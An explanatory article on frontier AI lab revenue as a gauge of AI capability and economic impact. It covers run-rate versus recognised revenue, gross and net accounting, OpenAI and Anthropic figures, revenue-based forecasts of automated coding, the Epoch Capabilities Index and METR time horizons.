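# Frontier AI lab revenue as a measure of AI capability and economic impact

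## What a lab's revenue figure counts

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two with the largest sales are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell access to their models. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription, while businesses mostly pay by the amount of text the models read and write. At the start of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $210 million a year, and Anthropic had barely begun selling. By the autumn of 2026, they were together taking in more than $10 billion a month.

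Forecasters and investors watch this growth for what it might show about AI itself. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, treats it as evidence of how useful the models have become, and discusses how much of it comes from technical progress and how much from the spread of existing models to more buyers. Revenue might therefore measure at least three things. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Diffusion is how widely the technology has spread through firms and households, and how deeply they use it. Economic value is the benefit to users minus the cost of the resources used to supply it.

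A lab's revenue, its models' capability and their economic impact often rise together, but not always. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers in fields such as cybersecurity, so nearly the same capability earns money in two very different markets. A company that gives its model away can spread it widely and earn no revenue from it. If a firm spends a million dollars on a lab's AI for a project that saves no money, the lab's revenue still rises by a million dollars.

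### Run rate and recognised revenue

In news stories, a lab's "revenue" can be either recognised revenue or run-rate revenue. Recognised revenue is the sales a company books under accounting rules for a past period, such as a quarter or a year. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a yearly figure. It is what the company would earn over the next twelve months if sales stayed at their current level. Some reports instead use annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of these figures, considers run-rate and annual recurring revenue similar for most AI companies, with some discrepancies.

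Anthropic's formula for its run rate reached the public through Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from an unnamed person familiar with the matter; Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced it on his blog. It has two parts:

run rate = 13 × (last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use) + 12 × (monthly subscription income)

Thirteen blocks of 28 days make 364 days, almost a full year. Each block contains exactly four of each weekday, so weekend dips in sales affect every block equally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a run rate of about $81 billion for that date in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the split between pay-by-use and subscription income was the same as earlier in the year, that figure is based on about $4.9 billion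 of pay-by-use sales in 28 days and $1.4 billion of subscriptions in a month.

A company's run rate matches its revenue for the year if sales are steady, but is much higher if sales grow fast. Suppose monthly sales grow at a constant rate that multiplies them by ten in a year, which is about 21% a month. If January's sales are 1, December's are 8.25 and the year's total is 42.5. The run rate at the end of December is 12 × 8.25, or 99, which is 2.3 times the year's sales. If sales triple in a year instead, the ratio is 1.6.

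Anthropic's history fits this quite well. The company published accounts for the first time in October 2026, when it filed a registration statement (Form S-1) to list its shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives the annual revenue figures from the filing: $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Epoch AI lists a press report of an $875 million run rate in early January 2025, 2.3 times the revenue for 2024.

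A year later the run rate was about $9 billion, according to You and Bye, while Anthropic recognised $4.585 billion in revenue for 2025. The ratio of 2.0 is a little lower than steady ninefold growth would give, because growth was faster early in the year. Subtracting the filing's subtotals from one another gives quarterly sales for 2025 of roughly $0.38 billion, $0.79 billion, $1.38 billion and $2.04 billion. Sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters and rose 48 percent between the third and fourth, so the final month's sales were closer to the year's monthly average than they would have been under steady growth.

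The gap matters most when someone compares a run rate with recognised revenue. Anthropic recognised about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and its run rate a month later was $81 billion. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook the run rate for a year's sales would overstate those sales by a factor of more than two.

### Gross and net reporting

A second choice is how to count sales through partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep part of the price. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer pays $100 for Claude and the cloud provider keeps $20. The lab ends up with $80 either way, but it books $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross reporting, and $80 of revenue under net reporting.

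Anthropic reports gross revenue from sales through cloud providers and records the providers' cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, and US accounting rules permit both treatments. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the treatment depends on whether the lab acts as principal or agent, which is determined by who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

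Switching to net reporting would apparently make little difference to Anthropic's revenue figure. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that it would lower the figure by 6 to 10 percent. The run rates at the time were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so Anthropic would still have led by about $19 billion to $21 billion.

The choice of method looks much more important for OpenAI. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had "grossed up" the number for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was $50 billion.

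If that is the whole explanation, partners keep about 29 percent of OpenAI's gross figure and only 6 to 10 percent of Anthropic's. The difference may be real, since Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models on a large scale through its Azure cloud and Copilot assistant. One of the leaked numbers may also be wrong. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the revision only partly to accounting.

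OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Even OpenAI's net revenue figure therefore includes money that it passes on to Microsoft.

### The series from 2023 to late 2026

These figures vary in reliability. An S-1 must contain independently audited annual accounts, so Anthropic's totals for 2023 to 2025 are the most reliable available. Its quarterly figures for 2026 come from the same filing but are the company's own unaudited figures. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the amendment that added the third-quarter results.

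OpenAI files no public accounts. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion became known because the company shared the figure with investors and someone told reporters. The Information reported it first, in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares it with $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which was up 18 percent from the first. The most recent figure, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), is a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

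In the table, "leaked" means the figure comes from press reports, mostly of investor documents, though a few older figures may come from executives' remarks. A tilde marks a number calculated from others in the same sources. Amounts are in billions of dollars. OpenAI's figures use its own method, which counts some revenue net, while Anthropic's are gross.

| Period or date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Reported by |
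|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Run rate | 1.3 (leaked) | 0.1 (leaked) | ~1.4 | Epoch AI |
| 2023, full year | Recognised | 1 (leaked) | 0.041 (audited) | ~1.0 | Epoch AI; Rijo |
| Start of 2024 | Run rate | 1.6 (leaked) | – | 2.1 (leaked) | Epoch AI; You and Bye |
| 2024, full year | Recognised | – | 0.386 (audited) | – | Rijo |
| Start of 2025 | Run rate | ~5.6 (leaked) | 0.875 (leaked) | 6.5 (leaked) | Epoch AI; You and Bye |
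| 2025, full year | Recognised | – | 4.585 (audited) | – | Rijo |
| Start of 2026 | Run rate | ~21 (leaked) | 9 (leaked) | 30 (leaked) | You and Bye |
| First quarter 2026 | Recognised | ~5.7 (leaked) | 4.731 (company-stated) | ~10.4 | Dina; Rijo |
| Second quarter 2026 | Recognised | 6.7 (leaked) | 11.555 (company-stated) | ~18.3 | Dina; Rijo |
| August 2026 | Run rate | over 40 (company-stated) | 65, end of July (leaked) | 105 (leaked) | Axios; You and Bye |
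| Third quarter 2026 | Recognised | 10 (leaked) | 16.956 (company-stated) | ~27.0 | Dina; Sacra's *Anthropic* |
| Latest | Run rate | 50, end of November (leaked) | 81, end of October (company-stated) | ~131 | EconoTimes; EconoTimes |

The entries for the start of 2024 are slightly inconsistent because they come from different press reports. When Epoch AI fitted growth curves to these early figures, it allowed for an error of about 30 percent either way in each amount and two weeks either way in its date. An error of that size matters little for a sixtyfold rise in under three years, but it can easily exceed the difference between two neighbouring months.

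The final total of $131 billion adds OpenAI's mostly net figure to Anthropic's gross one. Counting both labs' revenue gross, with OpenAI at its September figure of $70 billion, gives about $150 billion. Counting both net, which takes 6 to 10 percent off Anthropic's figure, gives about $125 billion. The choice of accounting method alone changes the total by about $25 billion, almost as much as both labs' combined run rate at the start of the year.

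### Who pays, and how

Customers who pay by use contributed $26.3 billion, or 79 percent, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions contributed $6.9 billion, or 21 percent, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic sells no advertising. OpenAI's mix is less clear. Blake reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said business customers' share of revenue rose above half in the third quarter of 2026. That figure does not separate metered use from flat fees. OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, one of its paid plans.

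The same amount of revenue can reflect very different use of a model, depending on how the lab earns it. Metered, or consumption, revenue rises and falls with the number of tokens, the fragments of text a few characters long that models read and write. An agent that spends the night rewriting a company's software therefore produces a much larger bill than a person who asks one question. Subscription revenue depends on the number of subscribers and largely not on what they do with the model, since a Claude subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same in a busy month as in an idle one. Advertising revenue depends on what other companies will pay for an audience's attention, which has little to do with how hard the model's task was.

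Usage-based revenue can also fall quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two months' sales at October's pace. Its run rate therefore mostly reflects recent usage, whereas in ordinary business software, where customers sign for a year or more, a run rate is close to committed revenue.

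Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from relatively few customers. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest supplied about a quarter. Over the twelve months to September, about 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 accounted for 74 percent of revenue, and around 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

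Existing customers drove much of the growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent, meaning their spending had grown roughly ninefold. As a measure of diffusion, the company's revenue mostly reflects how deeply a few thousand organisations use Claude, and much less how many people use it.

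### What the total leaves out, and what it counts twice

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate sales among companies whose main business is models. They earn 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information cited in The Decoder. You and Bye found no other dedicated model developer with a run rate above $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. But much of the world's AI use takes place elsewhere.

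The biggest omission from lab revenue is AI that large technology companies use in their own products. Google uses its own models to write the summaries at the top of its search results, and any extra advertising income from these summaries is counted as search revenue. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported £1.5 billion of revenue for 2023, but other parts of the group paid it that money for research, so the figure doesn't measure sales to outside customers. Epoch AI estimated those sales from web traffic and app downloads, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. It also judged that the internal benefit to Google might be much larger than the outside sales.

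Meta was a more extreme case in the period Epoch AI studied, up to early 2025. It published its Llama models as open weights, so anyone could download and run them on their own machines. It offered its chatbot free and sold no metered access. Any contribution Llama made to Facebook and Instagram was not recorded as AI revenue.

Open-weight models cause a similar gap at other companies. No lab books a sale when a firm runs a free model on its own computers, and if the firm rents the model from a hosting company, the host books the sale and the lab that built the model may get nothing. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A programmer who switches from Claude to a product like this reduces Anthropic's revenue, even if the amount of AI-written code stays the same.

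Resale creates the opposite problem, double counting. Suppose an app company charges a customer $100 a month for a legal assistant and pays a lab $60 for the model behind it. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $160, though the customer spent only $100. National accountants avoid this by counting only the value each firm adds to the inputs it buys. Lists of AI companies' revenue usually do not, and the total for the group of 34 start-ups may double-count some revenue because the group includes both labs and companies such as Perplexity and Cognition that build products on models. Gross reporting can cause the same error, because an analyst who adds Anthropic's sales to Amazon's income from reselling Claude counts Amazon's cut twice.

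The labs' combined revenue mostly avoids this problem because it counts the $60 only once, but it understates what final customers pay. In January 2025, Microsoft's AI business, which included Copilot and sales of models from OpenAI and others on Azure, reportedly had a run rate of $13 billion, twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Exponential View, a research newsletter, has tried to estimate the size of the whole generative AI market without double-counting. Its figure, cited by You and Bye, is about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, rising towards $200 billion by August. The two labs' $105 billion would then be a little over half of all spending on generative AI. That share is large enough to show the direction of the market, but total spending could still grow while the labs' revenue stays flat, or the reverse.

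### Price times quantity

Whatever a lab includes in its revenue, the total obeys an identity, a statement true by definition:

revenue = price × quantity

Revenue from metered sales is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the price per token, which is usually quoted in dollars per million tokens. A lab with several products adds up the revenue from each. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so a million dollars of revenue can come from 100 billion Sonnet tokens or 20 billion Fable tokens.

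Revenue's growth factor is likewise the growth factor of price multiplied by that of quantity. Anthropic's filing gives enough detail to estimate both roughly for one quarter. Revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. According to Nolan, the company estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so quantity, valued at the old prices, grew by a factor of 1.52. The average price fell by a little over 3 percent, a factor of 0.97, and multiplying the two factors gives the 1.47 growth factor of reported revenue.

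Even this split is coarse, because the number of tokens could have grown by much more than 52 percent if customers moved to cheaper models, or by much less if they moved to more expensive ones. Subscriptions have no fixed price per token, since the price falls as a subscriber uses more tokens for the same monthly fee.

Revenue is price times quantity. A more capable model can raise both the price buyers accept and the quantity they buy, because more tasks become worth handing over. Diffusion mainly affects quantity. Revenue does not separately count the economic value to buyers. A $5 task adds $5 to revenue whether it saves the buyer $500 of work or nothing. Revenue also does not subtract the cost of the computing used for the task.

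## The case that revenue is the most informative single number

In August 2026, You and Bye called the labs' combined revenue the most important number in AI, writing for themselves and not for Epoch AI as a whole. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about when AI might match people at most kinds of work, gives revenue nearly as much prominence. Its first piece of evidence is the rapid growth in AI revenue, and its second is a well-known graph of model capability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue more cautiously, as one of three ways to estimate when AI could take over the coding at a leading lab.

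### Why payment is good evidence

Customers spend their own money on AI, and many can stop at short notice, so a month's sales mostly reflect what buyers thought of the models that month. A law firm that tries Claude on its own contracts soon learns whether the model reads them well, and the firm's next bill reflects that judgment, even though no published test includes those contracts.

This evidence is weaker when the buyer is only experimenting or is spending money that came from the seller. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August forecast objected that much of 2026's AI revenue came from corporate pilot projects and vendor-financed computing deals, both of which could keep growing even if capability did not improve. The reader gave no figure for either.

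Revenue is also harder to game than a test. A lab can raise a test score without making its model more useful, by training on similar questions or publicising only the tests its model did well on. To inflate revenue in the same way, it would have to persuade thousands of firms to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Accounting choices can still raise the figure, as when OpenAI grossed up its run rate by $20 billion. But a change of method raises it only once, and the two labs' combined run rate grew fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026.

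A test also has a maximum score. Once models get everything right, it can't measure further improvement, and researchers have to write a harder test whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Revenue figures stay comparable as a lab grows, because a dollar means much the same whether the lab earns $1 billion or $50 billion.

Because revenue is measured in dollars, it can also be compared with the rest of the economy, unlike a score of 80 percent on a coding test. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at around one-thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that if the labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They call this "very naive" and not a reasonable forecast, but they find it useful for framing two possibilities: either growth slows within six years, or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

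The AI Futures Project includes a similar calculation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) but admits that there is "something silly" about it, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The forecasters argue that AI might be an exception because it can in principle do everything. They still preferred to extrapolate capability, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. The comparison with the economy is also rough, since a company's sales do not equal its contribution to world output.

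### Growth above $1 billion

Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue grow by over 100 percent a year. To do so, a company must win as much business in twelve months as it has built up in its whole history. Its keenest customers have usually bought already, and competitors have had time to copy the product. Market size also limits growth, because a company with a third of its market can double once but not twice. Exponential View, which You and Bye quote, observes that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off one or two years after they find a product that customers want.

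OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic grew faster. Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were almost fifteen times those of a year earlier, according to documents reported by Fortune (2026). Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics (2026)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that four such quarters in a row would multiply Anthropic's revenue by about 80, to some $800 billion a year, though it says projecting this would be stupid.

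People who doubt that this growth is so exceptional point to Zoom, Moderna and Nvidia. Zoom briefly doubled its revenue in a quarter during the pandemic, when its run rate was already above $1 billion. Its revenue grew because offices had closed and many more people needed video calls, while the capability of its software changed little.

Moderna's revenue grew about 2.5-fold in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of around $7 billion, because it was selling a Covid vaccine. The growth came from a new capability, but demand depended on an emergency, and growth collapsed when the emergency eased even though the vaccine still worked. Likewise, a fall in an AI lab's revenue would not show that its models had become worse.

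Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was still roughly doubling its revenue each year after its run rate passed $100 billion. This shows that growth this fast can continue at a very large scale. But Nvidia's growth comes from the same AI boom, so it isn't an independent precedent for the labs.

Anthropic's revenue grew more in its best quarter than Zoom's or Moderna's did in theirs, and from a higher starting point. Defenders of the revenue view add that demand for Claude was not driven by a pandemic. The labs' growth may have lasted so long because they replace their products every few months with more capable ones, while most companies improve a successful product only gradually.

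Growth has since slowed. You and Bye note that the labs' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn against taking these rough figures literally. Between August and late autumn, the run rate rose by only about a quarter. That pace is still close to doubling every year, so the labs remain near the threshold that few large companies pass.

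### Better models or more customers

You and Bye qualify their argument by noting that revenue can grow because the models improve or because existing models reach more customers, and both have clearly played a part in the past four years. Growth from better models can continue for as long as the models improve, but growth from reaching more customers slows a great deal after a few years, as a product runs out of new ones.

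The spread of a single product usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the market fills up. If each new level of capability opens a new market, total revenue is the sum of several such curves:

revenue at time t = K₁ × S(t − t₁) + K₂ × S(t − t₂) + K₃ × S(t − t₃) + …

Here S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, each K is the eventual size of one market, and each t is the date when that market is half full. If a new market opens every two years and each is ten times as large as the one before, total revenue can grow about tenfold every two years, even though each curve flattens. If no new market opens, or the new ones are small, the total flattens too.

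OpenAI's early history looks like one of these curves. GPT-3, its main language model before ChatGPT, was a niche product, and OpenAI's 2022 revenue was reportedly $28 million. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its revenue run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to a factor of three in 2024.

A second curve may have begun in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents became good enough for many more kinds of work. Coding agents were already selling well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update (2026)* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, reached a run rate of over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

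On this account, the 2026 surge could slow quickly once most programmers who want an agent have one. Revenue growth after that depends on how many more thresholds lie ahead. You and Bye suggest two: agents that can take on large projects, and agents that can automate white-collar work outside coding. If frontier AI as a whole instead follows a single curve, better models will add less and less revenue as the market fills.

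Total revenue can't show which picture is right while growth is fast, because a new curve and the steep part of an old one look alike. It also lags behind capability. You and Bye expect that if model progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted the existing models. They also predict that if test scores and revenue both grow briskly for another year and revenue passes $300 billion, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. Revenue could therefore grow strongly for several years without any improvement in the models.

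### From revenue to computing power

Revenue may also help produce the capability it is supposed to measure. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power makes better AI.

The loop starts when a lab releases a model that can do work its predecessors couldn't. Customers give it more tasks, and sales rise. If they pay more than it costs to serve them, the lab has money left over. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that computing power costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of electrical capacity, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At that peak, each dollar spent on serving customers would bring in three to five dollars. This is one estimate on an investor's blog, and it leaves out the cost of training.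 But Anthropic reported positive adjusted operating income for the second quarter of 2026, according to documents described in Fortune.

The lab then buys more computing power, and investors often supply much of the money. OpenAI was likely to spend more than $15 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Its annualized revenue that August was $13 billion, so sales alone could not have covered the bill. Investors paid the rest partly because they expected sales to keep growing.

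The lab uses some of the new computing power to serve customers and the rest to run experiments and train its next model. If that model can do more, sales rise again and the loop repeats.

The money for building more capable AI can also come from sources other than a lab's sales. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, describes a wider loop in which investment pays for computing power, more capable AI gradually automates people's tasks, and the extra output of the whole economy funds further investment. Google can pay for its computers out of advertising profits. Revenue is therefore most informative about the future capability of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on sales and on investors who watch those sales.

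### The AI Futures Project's revenue model

You and Bye point to a model from the AI Futures Project that links AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

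The method needs the leading lab's current run rate and the current score of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one scale. It also needs a guess at how much the leading lab will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. Its main assumption is that revenue grows exponentially with capability:

revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − current ECI) / 15)

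The 15 comes from past data, in which revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters put the best models' score at 161 points in August 2026 and its growth at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's own measurements show growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Rearranging the formula gives the improvement still needed:

points needed = 15 × log₁₀(revenue at the milestone / current revenue)

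Suppose the leading lab earns $65 billion a year now and will earn $1 trillion when the Automated Coder arrives. The models would need to gain about 18 points, or about 33 if the right figure were $10 trillion. A tenfold error in the revenue guess therefore changes the required gain by only 15 points, or about a year's progress at the recent rate.

The rest of the forecasters' model turns this level of capability into a date by simulating growth in computing power and research progress. Because the model ties revenue to capability and not directly to time, the forecast can allow for slower data centre construction, or for faster progress as AI does more of the research.

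The simulation then continues to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary. An Automated Coder lets a lab run experiments faster, but the lab still needs what the forecasters call research taste, which is good judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Revenue is not direct evidence of how fast AI acquires this skill, so the model's date for automated research depends heavily on other assumptions.

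The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue might not keep rising exponentially with capability. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of a lab's computing power serves customers. A lab can raise sales by moving computers from research to customers, but only until they have all been moved. Partly for these reasons, the forecasters assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years. With sixfold growth for every 15 points, the trillion-dollar example needs about 23 points instead of 18. One reader added that if several labs have similarly good models, competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

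Of the other two methods, one extrapolates the length of coding tasks that models can complete, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up the labs' own engineers. All three methods produced similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same simulation. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs but may still have leaned towards their existing views. They gave the most weight to the engineers' speed-up because it is clearer how much an Automated Coder would speed up engineers than how much revenue it would bring in.

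By November the forecasters had more direct evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Largely because of this estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier. None of the five simple models it lists uses revenue. In the three months to the end of October, Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown at a pace of about 2.4 times a year. That was well below the five- to sevenfold rate the forecasters had assumed in August, even though METR's estimate pointed to faster progress inside the company.

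## The case for measuring capability directly

Forecasters who see revenue as a record of demand for products would not be surprised by such a mismatch. They think the way to learn what models can do is to set them tasks and count how many they complete. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in an online discussion that extrapolating revenue is useful but gives much less evidence than his group's model, which starts from test results. He considers METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, about as good a guide as revenue and maybe a bit better, though he calls both hugely uncertain. Another participant broadly agreed with him but thought the gap was small, and favoured a weighted mix of the two. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that revenue trends change all the time, so forecasters should try to predict whatever drives them.

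### How sales and capability come apart

A model earns nothing until a lab sells it. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release, and the model completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could complete. Labs also use their models internally. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That work brings in no revenue, though it may speed up AI development more than most paid use does.

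Some extraordinary abilities earn little revenue. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Hardly anyone buys proofs of open conjectures, and OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. The same reasoning ability may later sell well in engineering or finance, but revenue would then reflect it only after a delay of months.

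A lab can also gain market share without having the best model. Fable 5 put Anthropic at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-2026, by 161 points to 160. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had last led the index with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. In the two years between, Anthropic's sales went from a small fraction of OpenAI's to well above them without Anthropic leading the index.

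Adding the labs' revenue together removes this problem, but the AI Futures Project's revenue method uses only the leading lab's run rate. Suppose that lab grows from $65 billion to $80 billion only by taking customers from a rival. Under the group's formula, the models would then appear to need 1.4 fewer points to reach the Automated Coder, or about a month's progress. The error is small, but it would grow if one lab took most of the market.

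Other causes of sales have little to do with what a model can do:

- **Distribution.** Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into Copilot, so an office that already buys Microsoft software can add them without finding a new supplier.
- **Product design.** Claude Code made Anthropic's models much easier for programmers to use, and its success owes something to the tool as well as to the models inside it.
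- **Restrictions.** Anthropic limits who may buy Mythos 5.1. Even customers who pay for Fable 5 don't always get Fable 5: Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that it fell back to the older Opus 4.8 on 9 percent of questions in two tests of knowledge.
- **Computing capacity.** A lab whose chips are all busy can't serve more customers, however good its model is. When it opens a new data centre, it can sell more of a model that hasn't changed.

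### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Because the index draws on many tests, it can compare models too far apart for any single one. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and estimates them all together from the available scores. The curve for each test is logistic:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88 percent, one 20 points above 98 percent, and one 30 points above 99.8 percent. The last ten points of capability barely change the score, so it is hard to tell which models are better from a test they have all nearly mastered.

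Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, but in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, with 166 points, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 second, with 164. On mathematics tests, Astra scored 170, a record. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164. A single overall score hides this difference, which matters for revenue because coding agents have sold well. By November, the two labs' newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, had taken the top two places.

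### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed a scale in more familiar units in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

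A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in ten hours. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone familiar with the work.

The longest time horizons have been hard to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

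*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

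The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

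Lewis (2026) takes this objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up. Each extra billion dollars of revenue is the same amount of money, but it may not reflect the same gain in capability.

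### Tests of paid professional work

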